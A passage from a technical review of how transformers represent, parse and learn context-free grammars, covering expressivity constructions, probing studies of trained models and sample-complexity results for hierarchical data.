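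For soft attention, Hahn proved a weaker limit, assuming a network of fixed size with smooth operations. In a string of length n, changing one earlier symbol changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But changing one bracket can mean that the next closing bracket must be `]` instead of `)`. In long strings the model has nearly the same vector in both cases, so it cannot predict each bracket with confidence, and its average loss stays above the minimum by a fixed amount. This does not limit accuracy, because the model might still give the correct bracket a slightly higher probability every time.

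Yao and colleagues avoid these limits by changing the assumptions. They restrict the depth to m, and one of their two constructions uses layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard length and can amplify very small differences.

Their hard-attention construction has m + 1 layers. In each of the first m layers, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. Matching neighbours cancel out, which exposes the next pair to the following layer. The final layer checks for errors and leftover brackets. Because some heads attend to later positions, the design is better suited to judging complete strings than to predicting the next symbol.

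The other construction predicts the next symbol with only two layers, whatever the value of m. It finds the top of the stack by matching depths, as described above. In the first layer, one head averages over the string so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. At position i, this gives the depth divided by i. That number is ambiguous, since it is 1 after `(` and also 1 after `([`. The feed-forward layer uses layer normalisation to remove the division by i, and turns the depth into a point uᵢ on a circle, with a different angle for each depth. In the second layer, the score that position i gives to position j is

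20m² (uᵢ · uⱼ) + 2oⱼ + j/n,

where oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The first term favours positions with the same depth, the second favours opening brackets, and the third favours recent positions. The innermost open bracket gets the highest score.

This proof assumes that the model represents position i as the fraction i/n, that the second-layer head puts all its weight on the highest score, and that the number of bits per value grows with log n. Yao and colleagues prove that hard-attention networks with less precision cannot recognise even brackets nested two deep. But the transformer's memory at each position grows only with log k, whereas a recurrent network with fixed precision needs memory in proportion to m log k.

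According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a one-layer transformer cannot recognise Dyck languages if its size grows more slowly than the length of the string. Hayakawa and Sato (2025) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* that a transformer can work out positions and depths without a special position encoding, as long as each string has a start symbol and each position reads only from earlier ones.

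### Constructions for context-free grammars

Zhao and colleagues construct a transformer that can also run the full inside-outside algorithm. Its first layer handles spans of two words, the next spans of three, and so on. Each position stores the inside probabilities of the spans that start or end there. To fill in a longer span, an attention head compares the vectors at the span's two ends, and the attention score is the sum in the inside formula. Ordinary soft attention would rescale this score, so the construction uses a simpler function that leaves positive scores unchanged. The later layers compute the outside weights, from the longest spans down to the shortest.

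The theorem covers sentences of up to L words and models that read the whole sentence at once, as BERT does. It requires 2L − 1 layers and, in the smaller of two versions, one head per nonterminal in every layer. A grammar from the Penn Treebank with 1,600 nonterminals and sentences of 25 words would require about 50 layers, each with 1,600 heads, and vectors of 80,000 numbers. The BERT model that Zhao and colleagues use for comparison has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and vectors of 768 numbers.

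Tracking only the most common nonterminals and compressing the probabilities reduces the number of heads to 15 and the vectors to about 1,000 numbers. The resulting trees score 71.3 out of 100 for agreement with the Treebank's phrases, compared with 78.8 for the exact algorithm and less than 40 for a baseline that always branches to the right. This version is only somewhat wider than BERT, but it still needs about 50 layers for a 25-word sentence, roughly four times as many as BERT has.

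In Nandakumar and colleagues' construction, the number of layers depends on the grammar, not the sentence. Their theorem covers left-to-right models and non-recursive grammars with a fixed number of levels, d, where all rules for a given symbol have the same length. The model has d transformer blocks followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers. Sentence length can grow exponentially with d, so the number of layers can be much smaller than the sentence length.

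The construction deals with unknown boundaries by treating every tree shape separately. A known shape fixes the position of every phrase, so attention can depend on position alone. However, each block needs one head for every possible shape, and Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight for complex real text such as the Penn Treebank. The theorem's requirement is also weak, because the model only has to give almost no probability to symbols that cannot come next. After *a b a* in the small grammar, both letters are possible, so a model that gave *a* a probability of 0.01 would meet the requirement, although the correct value is 0.75.

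Zhou, Wang and Yang describe another construction in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (2026). It parses with probabilistic grammars whose rules each produce two symbols, and its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the string length. In a balanced tree, the number of levels grows the same way (a string of 1,024 symbols has ten levels above it, for example), so the construction uses a fixed number of layers per level. Parley notes that the paper's experiments used only trees of one fixed shape, so they did not test the harder problem of finding boundaries.

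*Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that transformers with two extra resources can recognize every context-free language, including recursive and ambiguous ones. These transformers can repeat a block of layers more times for longer strings and use blank symbols added to the end of the string as working memory.

The construction relies on the fact that every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces no larger than half the original, rounded up. The algorithm cuts the parse tree at such a node and checks the pieces in parallel. One piece is a complete phrase, and the other is a phrase with a gap in it, much like the spans that outside weights describe. Repeated halving takes a number of rounds proportional to log n. The algorithm needs space to try every possible cut because the right one is not known in advance.

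| Languages | Blank symbols, in proportion to | Repetitions, in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| All context-free languages | n⁶ | log n |
| Unambiguous: at most one tree per string | n³ | (log n)² |
| Unambiguous, with at most one nonterminal in each rule's output | n² | log n |

For a string of 25 symbols, n⁶ is about 244 million and n³ is 15,625, so the general result has little bearing on models of practical size. The proofs assume hard attention that averages over tied positions, and precision that grows with log n. They also allow some heads to read from later positions. If all heads read only from earlier ones, the number of blank symbols needed rises by another factor of n. The theorems cover deciding whether a string belongs to the language, not computing the probability of the next symbol.

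Some of these languages probably require repeating layers. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), no transformer of fixed depth can evaluate every nested Boolean formula, and the true formulas form an unambiguous context-free language. Fixed depth is enough for Dyck languages, and every context-free language can be produced from a Dyck language by filtering and relabelling. But relabelling can hide which symbols were brackets, and recovering them is the difficult part of parsing.

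### Why existence does not imply learning

In all these proofs, a person chooses the weights, whereas training reaches its weights through many small changes from a random start. There may be no path of such changes to the constructed weights, or training may reach a different solution first. The constructions can also depend on small numerical differences. For example, in the two-layer bracket model, the vectors for neighbouring depths become harder to tell apart as m grows.

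A theorem shows that inside-outside has the lowest possible error. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models trained to fill in missing words learn something about parsing. But any other method that gives the same probabilities has the same error, so the theorem also leaves open which method a transformer uses. For the small grammar, a list of 15 predictions, one for every possible beginning of a string, does just as well without representing A or B. Such a list becomes impossibly long for larger grammars, so some kind of shared structure is more likely there, but this does not determine which kind.

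Jerad and colleagues proved that a transformer with repeated layers and no blank symbols can evaluate true/false formulas perfectly if each operator comes after its inputs. When they trained such models, the best of five runs reached 75% accuracy, compared with 67% for models of fixed depth. The extra depth helped, as the theory suggests, but training did not produce a model that evaluates the formulas perfectly.

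*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports a similar gap. Transformers trained from scratch learned bracket languages with a maximum depth of four at every size tested, but with unlimited depth they succeeded only up to size 64. The most permissive theories in the comparison predict that unlimited depth is easy, while several stricter ones predict that it is hard, so this failure could be due to either the architecture or the training. Models also failed on large inputs in binary addition, but their accuracy improved with more data and varied widely between runs. More data cannot change what an architecture can express, so the obstacle there was probably learning.

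*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reaches this conclusion about earlier work in general, and blames the training procedure more than the limits of the models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls linking the formal results to trained models a central challenge for the field. A failure in training also doesn't prove that a model is incapable of a task. Parley could not train three-layer models to the optimum on a three-level grammar with varying trees, but he only conjectured that a fourth layer was needed, because training might have missed suitable weights.

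A proof can sometimes help predict what training will achieve. Yao and colleagues trained models on bracket strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,400. Models with at least two layers reached near-perfect accuracy at the training lengths with all three position encodings. Only models using the encoding that matched the proof, a single number proportional to the position, were as accurate on the longer strings.

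Constructions also give researchers specific things to look for in trained models. If a model matches depths as in the two-layer construction, its vectors should contain the depth after the first layer, and a head in the second layer should attend to the innermost open bracket. Researchers had often found this attention pattern in trained models in earlier experiments. If a model runs inside-outside as in the construction by Zhao and colleagues, the probabilities of short phrases should appear in earlier layers than those of long ones, at the positions where the phrases begin and end.

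## What do transformers trained on context-free grammars compute?

Allen-Zhu and Li treat good predictions as only a small step towards showing that a model uses dynamic programming, because other methods can predict as well as the inside-outside algorithm. They first measured how well their models had learned the cfg3 grammars, then looked for signs of the algorithm in the models' vectors and attention patterns.

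### How well the models learned the grammars

The standard model uses the design of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. Strings can have up to 729 symbols, but half of those from cfg3f, the hardest grammar, have between 191 and 302.

GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text (*absolute* positions). Allen-Zhu and Li also trained two newer designs in which attention depends on the distance between two symbols. One learns an adjustment for each distance (*relative* positions). The other rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their position, so the comparison reflects how far apart the symbols are (*rotary* positions).

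To test completion, they gave each model the first 50 symbols of a new string, let it generate the rest, and used a parser to check whether the whole string was grammatical. The model sampled each symbol from its predicted probabilities, which makes the test strict because small chances of error add up. If each symbol had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of 200-symbol completions would contain a mistake.

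The models with relative or rotary position encodings were nearly perfect at completing strings and generating them from scratch, but accuracy fell to about 30% when the opening symbols contained random errors. The original GPT-2 design learned the easier grammars well, but not the two hardest, cfg3g and cfg3f.

A model could pass this test by producing a few safe strings over and over. To check for this, Allen-Zhu and Li used the reasoning behind the birthday paradox. If 20,000 random samples contain no repeats, the model can probably produce at least on the order of 20,000², or 400 million, distinct strings. That is more than the model's parameter count, so it could not have stored them as a list. A model might also reuse the same few trees and vary only the last step of each derivation, so Allen-Zhu and Li parsed the generated strings and compared the sequences of hidden symbols. The sequences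 two levels above the text were already this diverse, and the pattern matched that of strings from the true grammar.

The models' next-symbol probabilities were also close to the exact ones. The original design again did worse. On cfg3g and cfg3f, its frequency for each symbol at each position visibly differed from the correct one.

In another experiment, each terminal stood for a set of words, as "noun" stands for many nouns, and the models saw only the words. When the sets did not overlap, every design produced grammatical strings at least 89% of the time, and usually more than 98%. The hardest version had 90 words, some of which belonged to several sets. When all the words in a set were equally likely, 72.7% of the whole strings generated by the original design were grammatical, compared with 97.8% for the design with relative positions. The models had given words from the same set similar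 initial vectors, so they had learned the word classes without labels.

### Reading the parse tree from the vectors

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the table entries on the correct parse tree by training probes to predict the hidden symbol above each position at every level.

An ordinary linear probe, which reads one vector at a time, could not do this. At the first symbol of a string, a left-to-right model has seen almost nothing of the phrase it is in, so the vector there cannot contain the phrase's symbol. Their probe instead combines the last-layer vectors from the whole string. For position i, it computes

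Gᵢ = Σᵣ Σₖ wᵣ(i, k) fᵣ(hₖ),

where hₖ is the vector at position k, each fᵣ is a linear function that scores every possible hidden symbol, and wᵣ(i, k) is a learned weight. There are 16 such functions. The weights depend only on the two positions, not on which symbols occupy them, so the probe remains linear and cannot search the string for phrase boundaries itself. Using the same 16 functions at every position also keeps it trainable. A separate linear map from a full window of 512 vectors would have 393,216 inputs.

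These are the percentages of symbols that the probe predicted correctly on new strings from cfg3f. Level 6 is just above the text, and level 2 is just below the root.

| Model | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, absolute positions | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT, relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT, rotary positions | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
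| GPT, attention set by distance alone | 100 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| GPT, fixed uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained GPT | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, learns by filling in missing symbols. Its vectors revealed the lower levels of the tree at least as accurately as the GPT models' vectors did, but the upper levels less accurately. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the nearest 20 or so symbols are usually enough to fill a gap, so the model can usually do it without working out the top of the tree. DeBERTa also had less to learn from, since it predicted only 15% of the symbols in its training text, while the GPT models predicted all of them.

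Because this probe reads the whole string, it does not show where the model stores the information. In a second experiment, the probe could read only the vector at position i, or that vector and its two neighbours. This was enough to identify a phrase's symbol accurately at the phrase's last token, by which point a left-to-right model has read the entire phrase.

Naming the symbol at that point still takes some parsing. In cfg3f, no two symbols share an expansion, so all the ambiguity comes from not knowing where phrases begin and end. Suppose a phrase has just ended and the last three symbols are *3 1 2*. The phrase could be a 7, which can become *3 1 2*, or an 8, which can become *1 2*, if the *3* belongs to the previous phrase, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's example of a 9 and an 8 that produce *3 3 1 2*. To name the phrase, the model has to work out where it began. At level 2, where a string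 has only two or three phrases, the beginning is typically about 100 symbols back.

The local probe identifies which phrase has ended, given that one has ended. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the model must also detect the ending, and they trained separate probes for this, which succeeded with the same local vectors. A position can remain ambiguous until the next few symbols arrive, which is one reason to include a neighbouring position in the probe's input. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the probing at each of the 12 layers, symbols near the root became decodable only in the deeper layers, as expected if the model builds large phrases from small ones.

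### Attention between phrase ends

Dynamic programming has to combine the symbols of completed phrases as well as store them. In the string *a b a a* from the small grammar, an A covers positions 1 to 2 and a B covers positions 3 to 4, and together they form an S. If the model stores each phrase at its last token, the A is at position 2 and the B is at position 4, so position 4 has to read from position 2 to find the S. In general, the end of one phrase should attend to the end of the phrase just before it.

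Raw attention patterns do not test this well. Most heads in the trained models attended mainly according to distance, with some looking at nearby symbols and others further back. A head that always looked three symbols back would often land on a phrase end, because the lowest phrases are two or three symbols long. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore calculated each head's average attention at each distance and subtracted it:

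Bᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ − (average attention between positions i − j apart).

A positive value means that position i attends to position j more than the distance between them would predict.

These corrected values were highest when j was the last token of a phrase, and they dropped sharply when j was one token to either side. They were higher still when i was also a phrase end. Among pairs of phrase ends, attention was strongest between the closest ones, with distance counted in phrases rather than symbols. This held both within and between levels of the tree. Different layers specialised in different levels.

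The links between levels matter because a language model has to predict what comes next as well as recognise what has ended. After reading an A in the small grammar, a model can predict a B only if it has also stored the fact that an S is under way. That fact was available before the A began. In a longer string, that earlier position is the end of the previous phrase, often at another level. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as a second dynamic program, which records which symbols can follow each prefix and resembles the outside half of the inside-outside algorithm. It requires the same kind of read from one phrase end to another. To get the probabilities right, the model would have to store how likely each symbol is, not just whether it is possible, but the pattern of reads would be much the same.

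### How strong is the case for dynamic programming?

The untrained network's scores show how well a probe can do without any learned parsing. The network's vectors still contain the input symbols and their positions, scrambled by random weights. The score of 68.6% at level 2 of cfg3f is about what guessing would give. The root can become *20 21*, *20 20*, *20 19 21* or *21 19 19*. If there are two parts, the first is always 20 and the second is equally likely to be 20 or 21. If there are three, the middle one is always 19 and each of the others has two equally likely values. Someone who knew only the number of parts and which part each position was in would be right at about 70% of positions. The string's length is a good clue to the number of parts.

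The rotary model's 94.2% is therefore weaker evidence of learned parsing than it would be if the untrained network had scored close to zero. Still, the rotary model made only about one fifth as many errors as the untrained network. On an easier grammar, cfg3h, the untrained network reached 92.8% at the same level, which leaves little room for a trained model to improve. The result is clearer in the middle of the tree, at level 4 of cfg3f, where the untrained network scored 44.6% and the rotary model 95.2%.

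The scores for detecting phrase ends need even more careful interpretation, because only about 1% of positions in a cfg3f string end a level-2 phrase. A probe that always answered "no" would be right about 99% of the time. The untrained network scored 99.4% and the rotary model 99.8%.

Even a perfect score would show only that the correct tree can be decoded. A dynamic program also stores phrases that turn out to be wrong, such as the A at positions 2 to 3 of *a b a a*. Allen-Zhu and Li call the entries on the correct tree the "backbone" and say that a program needs only these to certify a string. But a program that reads from left to right cannot identify those entries in advance. A different parser could wait until each phrase was certain, store the phrase's symbol at its end, and read it back when the next phrase was complete. It would produce the same probe results and much the same attention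 pattern without filling in a table of alternatives.

Accurate predictions are evidence that the models do not use the simplest parsers of this kind. When the text so far fits several trees, a model has to weigh them to get the next-symbol probabilities right, but the probes for the correct symbols do not show how the network represents these competing possibilities or their weights.

The attention result is a correlation, and subtracting the effect of distance rules out only one possible explanation. The mix of symbols at phrase ends also differs from the mix elsewhere. In cfg3f, roughly 30% of all symbols are 3s, but only about 15% of phrases end in a 3, because this happens only when a 9 becomes *3 3*. A head that attended more to 1s and 2s than to 3s would therefore attend more to phrase ends than distance predicts. This would not explain why attention favours the nearest phrase end,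 so the overall pattern still suggests that attention follows the grammar. But it does not show what information the heads move, or whether the model's predictions depend on that information.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained two further models. In one, attention weights are learned but depend only on the distance between tokens. The other has fixed attention, with eight heads in each layer that always average over the previous 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 or 255 tokens. Because each model's attention is the same for every string, it cannot depend on where phrases end, and subtracting the average attention at each distance would leave essentially nothing.

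Both models still generated strings better than the original GPT-2 design, though not as well as the model with relative positions. Probes recovered the hidden symbols from their vectors just as accurately. At level 2, the probe scored 93.5% on both the model with uniform attention and the one with relative positions. A network can therefore make the parse tree decodable without attending from phrase end to phrase end. In the abstract of their 2025 version, Allen-Zhu and Li call uniform attention "surprisingly effective" and present it as the motivation for later work on language model design.

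This does not rule out dynamic programming, even in the model with uniform attention. Its feed-forward layers could mark phrase ends so that they stand out in an average over many tokens, and its 12 layers give it many chances to combine those averages. The remaining gap in generation also suggests that attention to content helps. But boundary attention cannot be the only way these networks process the grammar, and a high probe score is not evidence that a network uses it. The models with relative and uniform attention had equal probe scores at level 2 but differed in how well they generated strings, so the probe also does not measure something that matters for performance.

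Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge several of these limits. They cannot single out one dynamic program or determine the function of each neuron, but they found roles for some heads and vectors that "correlate with dynamic programming". They also agree that attention by position alone does better than the original GPT-2, although they take the remaining gap as a sign that position alone is not enough. They trained each model only once per setting and reported no confidence intervals, choosing instead to use their compute on more grammars and designs. Small differences between the designs, such as 93.5% versus 94.2%, may therefore be due to chance.

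Allen-Zhu and Li have described their finding more cautiously over time. An early version of their paper argued that GPT-like models learn these grammars by "implementing standard dynamic programming". The 2025 abstract says that attention patterns "align closely with the information flow" of dynamic-programming parsers. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* describes the finding more strongly, citing it and the work of Zhao and colleagues on missing words as showing that transformers approximately implement the inside algorithm. The probes and attention maps support the weaker conclusion that the trained models store the symbols such an algorithm needs and tend to move information along the routes it would use.

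### Models that fill in missing symbols

Transformers can be compared more closely with an exact algorithm when the tree has a fixed shape. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict either the root of the tree or a missing symbol in their 16-symbol strings. Each position could hold one of four symbols. With enough labelled examples of the full tree, the networks predicted the root correctly every time.

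This is less impressive than it sounds, because each pair of symbols in this grammar has only one possible parent. Once all 16 symbols are visible, someone who knows the rules could look up each pair's parent, repeat this with the parents, and reach the root in four steps. The task is harder when symbols are missing or the string comes from one of the filtered grammars, where the upper part of the tree is weakened and the text no longer determines the root.

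In those cases, the networks' predicted probabilities closely matched the output of belief propagation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues regard this as highly significant because a network trained to name the root is given only the correct answer for each string, never the exact probabilities. However, training error is lowest when a network predicts the exact probabilities, so any sufficiently successful network should come close to them on strings like those in its training data, whatever method it uses.

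Their tests on unfamiliar strings are more informative. They trained a network on one version of the grammar and tested it on another. For example, they gave strings from a filtered grammar to a network trained on the full tree. Belief propagation with the full tree's rules makes mistakes on such strings because it assumes relationships that are no longer there, and the network's accuracy fell to the same level as the algorithm's. The two also matched when networks trained on filtered strings had to name the root of full ones. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect a network to make the same mistakes as a particular algorithm on strings it has never had to predict.

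Garnier-Brun and colleagues also compared the network's predictions for missing symbols with those of belief propagation on strings of uniformly random symbols, and again found close agreement. The network had trained on 262,144 of the about 4.3 billion possible strings of this length, so it could not have memorised the answers and had instead learned a function that agrees with belief propagation well beyond its training data.

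Different procedures can still compute the same function. Belief propagation normally takes ten steps on a tree of this depth, counting its passes up and down, so the four-layer networks could not have given each step its own layer. Garnier-Brun and colleagues propose a way to fit the algorithm into four layers, and report that the trained networks are compatible with it. Average attention reflected the structure of the tree, and probes at different layers showed that the network took account of relationships within successively larger blocks of the string. The researchers had matched the number of layers to the number of levels in the tree to make this kind of comparison easier. Most of the experiments also used a single random grammar, although tests on other grammars gave similar results.

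Zhao and colleagues had earlier probed masked-word models trained on text from a probabilistic grammar of English, and recovered approximate parse trees and the probabilities that inside-outside assigns to spans. These probabilities provide part of what the probes for correct symbols leave out, since they measure how strongly the rest of the sentence supports one reading over another. Garnier-Brun and colleagues say that such probing pointed towards the optimal algorithm but did not identify a fully plausible way for the network to implement it. They also cite Khalighinejad and colleagues (2023), who found that transformers reconstructing the most likely parse tree sometimes performed worse than the optimal algorithm when the grammar was highly ambiguous.

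The close match with belief propagation doesn't contradict DeBERTa's poor scores near the root of cfg3f, because the tasks are very different. DeBERTa read strings of several hundred symbols with unknown phrase boundaries, and it could get most of the answer from the nearest symbols. The networks in the fixed-tree experiments read 16 symbols, and position alone determined which ones belonged together. When the task was to name the root, they also had to learn the top of the tree. The two results therefore don't show whether reading in both directions is better or worse for learning a grammar.

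### From local patterns to a summary of the context

Left-to-right models have the further problem of turning everything they have read into a prediction from the vector at the last position. Zhou, Wang and Yang studied this in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* by training ordinary transformers to predict the next symbol in strings generated by probabilistic grammars. Their models closely matched the exact next-symbol probabilities. Probes found information that classical parsing algorithms use. Early layers collected local patterns, and later layers combined these into a compact summary of the context.

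In the small grammar, an early layer might record after *a b a* that the first pair is *a b*, which fits either A or B. The model no longer needs the letters of that pair to predict the fourth letter. Its summary needs to contain only the relative weights of the two possible second phrases, 0.25 for a B and 0.05 for an A, and the fact that the second phrase has begun with *a*. Many longer beginnings would lead to the same few numbers, so a model that computed them could discard much of the detail its early layers had collected.

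This account fits the layer-by-layer results for the cfg3 grammars, where symbols near the root became decodable only in deeper layers. But it gives the later layers a different purpose than they would have in a parser, which would use them to complete the tree. Predicting the next symbol requires only the parts of the tree that affect it. Once a phrase is complete, the symbols inside it may no longer be needed.

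*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* also compares the trained models with the transformer that Zhou, Wang and Yang designed to parse the same kind of grammar, and reports that the trained models' predictions and internal vectors "closely mirror" those of the design. This comparison is more specific than looking for features that every dynamic program shares, because the design sets out what each layer should contain. Finding the right symbols in the wrong layer would be evidence against a match. Similar vectors could still arise from a different computation. The experiments also used trees of one fixed shape, so the trained models did not have to find phrase boundaries.

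The four studies differ in what they compared with the exact algorithm:

| Study | Prediction task | Tree shape | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Next symbol | Varies | Symbols on the correct tree; reads between phrase ends |
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | Root or missing symbol | Fixed | Output probabilities, including on unfamiliar strings |
| *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* | Next symbol | Fixed | Output probabilities; vectors at each layer of a designed model |
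| Zhao and colleagues | Missing word | Varies | Parse trees and span probabilities |

The best evidence that a network computes the same function as an exact algorithm comes from 16-symbol strings with known boundaries. For long strings with unknown boundaries, the evidence from left-to-right models is mainly about the phrases on the correct tree. These models provide much less evidence about the rejected alternatives, which take up most of a dynamic program's computation on an ambiguous grammar.

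## In what order do models learn the levels of a hierarchy?

Networks trained on randomly drawn grammars usually learn the lowest level of the tree first and the top level last. The main explanation is that a network has to infer the hidden symbols from correlations between the symbols in the text, and these correlations are weaker for higher levels. Two symbols with the same parent correlate strongly, but two whose nearest common ancestor is high in the tree correlate weakly, so the network needs more text to tell their correlation from chance.

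### Why higher levels need more data

The effect appears in the small grammar. In its four-letter strings, the third and fourth letters come from the same phrase. Both are *a* with probability 0.30, compared with 0.33 if they were independent, a gap of 0.03. The first and fourth letters come from different phrases and are related only through the root. Both are *a* with probability 0.325, compared with 0.33 if they were independent, so the gap is only 0.005.

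An estimate of such a gap from P strings has a random error of about 0.24/√P. The error falls to 0.03 after about 66 strings and to 0.005 after about 2,400. A correlation six times weaker therefore takes 36 times as many strings to detect.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, made this calculation for the random hierarchy model with a fixed tree, where the network has to predict the last symbol of a string from all the others. Suppose each level has v symbols, each symbol has m rules that produce pairs, and f = m/v is the fraction of all pairs that the rules allow. If the nearest common ancestor of the last symbol and some other symbol lies h levels above the text, the typical size of their correlation is

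√((1 − f) / (v³ m²ʰ⁻¹)).

The random error in an estimate from P strings is 1/√(v²P). The two are equal when

Pₕ = v m²ʰ⁻¹ / (1 − f).

Each extra level multiplies the required data by m², because the grammar makes one more random choice on each of the two branches that lead down to the symbols. With 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, the formula gives these values:

| Height of common ancestor | Strings needed | Earlier symbols the network can then use |
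|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 340 | 1 |
| 2 | about 22,000 | 3 |
| 3 | about 1.4 million | 7 |

The same correlations let the network group pairs that share a parent and then detect patterns among the groups. A network that learned each string separately would need far more data. With four levels, this grammar produces about 10¹⁵ strings, while the formula predicts that the network needs about 90 million.

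Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on this grammar and on a version with 11 rules per symbol. As they increased the training data, the error on new strings fell in steps, at close to the predicted amounts of data. When they gave a model only the nearest few symbols, its error fell in the early steps and then stopped falling. The later steps therefore came from using more distant symbols.

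They also tested whether networks represent the hidden symbols, by changing the tree behind a string in two ways. One change replaces a hidden symbol with a different one, and the other keeps the symbol but redraws the rule that expands it, which changes the text. If a vector encodes the hidden symbol and nothing beneath it, only the first change should affect it. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter along the whole string, the vectors began to behave this way at about the amounts of data where the error dropped. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* reports a similar sequence in four-layer transformers. Their last-layer vectors became sensitive to higher and higher hidden symbols, and after each step they became largely insensitive again to how the grammar had expanded the symbol.

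### What the sample-size results assume

The *sample complexity* of a task is the number of examples a learner needs to master it. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), which introduced the random hierarchy model, studied networks that learn to name the root from labelled strings. For a tree with L levels, where each symbol has m rules and each rule produces s symbols, it found that the number of examples a deep network needs grows as mᴸ, which is a power of the string length. For a shallow network, the number grows as m raised to the power sᴸ, which is exponential in the string length. With m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, these come to 512 and about 17 million, leaving out constant factors.

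When the task is to name the root, the lowest level of the hierarchy takes the most data to learn, because the symbols at the bottom of the tree have the weakest correlation with the label at the top. A network still has to learn the bottom rules first, since it cannot recognise large phrases without small ones. Once it has enough data to learn those rules, it also has enough for all the others. In last-symbol prediction, by contrast, the lowest level needs the least data and each higher level needs more, which is why the error falls in separate steps.

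These results were first supported by heuristic arguments and experiments. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved the part about deep networks for root naming. Their convolutional network has one layer per level, and they train the layers one at a time, starting at the bottom. Each layer learns to predict the root from the first group of symbols at its level. Groups with the same parent lead to the same predicted probabilities, so the layer gives them nearly the same vector, and the next layer can treat that vector as the parent.

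The proof assumes that every symbol has the same number of equally likely rules and that no group of symbols has two possible parents. It also assumes that groups with different parents differ enough in what they reveal about the root. Ren and colleagues show that randomly drawn rules usually meet this last condition, at least in one range of grammar sizes and if the first symbol of each group stays uniformly distributed. The designer must also know s, so that the network can divide the string correctly. The result does not cover transformers or ordinary training, which adjusts all layers together. The claim about shallow networks still rests on heuristics and experiments. For last-symbol prediction, Cagnetta and Wyart say that no proof connects their strategy to what gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does in a deep network.

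*Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* gives an algorithm that can find the rules from labelled strings even when phrases can be pairs or triples. The algorithm measures how each pair and triple of neighbours correlates with the root. Some neighbours belong to different phrases, but if the grammar has many symbols, those from the same phrase contribute most to the average. A triple can also correlate with the root just because two of its symbols form a phrase, so the algorithm subtracts the contribution of those pairs. It then groups pairs and triples with matching correlations under a common parent and repeats the process one level up.

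The required number of strings is roughly

(p₂²/2)¹⁻ᴸ v m₃ m₂ᴸ⁻¹,

where p₂ is the probability that a symbol expands into a pair, and m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of pair and triple rules per symbol. With three levels and f fixed at a quarter, this grows as v⁵, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data by 32. The paper proves that the algorithm finds the rules when v is very large, but only conjectures that neural networks need the same amount of data. Its experiments support the conjecture. When the researchers divided the amount of training data by the predicted requirement, the learning curves for different values of v nearly coincided. One assumption remains throughout: every branch of the tree must have the same number of levels, which rules out recursion.

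### Four plateaus in last-symbol prediction

Parley looked inside transformers to find the order in which they learn the levels. The transformers predict the last symbol of strings whose trees vary in shape. His grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols per level. It allows a quarter of all possible pairs and triples, which gives each symbol two pair rules and 16 triple rules. During training, each symbol was equally likely to expand into a pair or a triple. For the test, he used only strings in which every expansion is a triple, so each was 27 symbols long.

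Only about one in 8,000 training strings has this shape. The last saved copy of the model had been trained on about 270 million strings, including some 33,000 of this shape. The grammar can produce such strings in about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ ways, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

The error on the test strings fell in stages, with plateaus between them. Parley predicted the height of each plateau from the grammar. He measured error in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Guessing among n equally likely symbols gives an error of ln n, so a model that guesses among all eight symbols has an error of ln 8, or 2.08.

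Suppose a model knows that the last three symbols form one phrase. Given the first two, the grammar allows a quarter of the eight possible third symbols, or vf = 2 on average, so the error is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But in the training strings the last phrase may also be a pair, in which case the last symbol depends only on the one before it. That reading has about two candidates as well. A model that can't tell which reading is correct has to divide its probability between them. If the candidates never overlapped, it would have four to choose from. Allowing for overlap, the error is

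ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 = 0.69 + 0.52 = 1.21 nats.

This is the first plateau. The model reaches the second, at 0.69, when it can identify the last phrase of a test string as a triple. It can do this by detecting that the three symbols before that phrase also form a valid triple, because two valid triples in a row rarely occur by chance.

To go further, the model has to narrow down the parent of the last phrase. Suppose N parents are possible. Between them they have 16N triples, out of 512 conceivable ones. The true last symbol always fits, and each of the other seven fits with probability (16N − 1)/511, so the expected number of candidates is

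1 + 7 (16N − 1) / 511.

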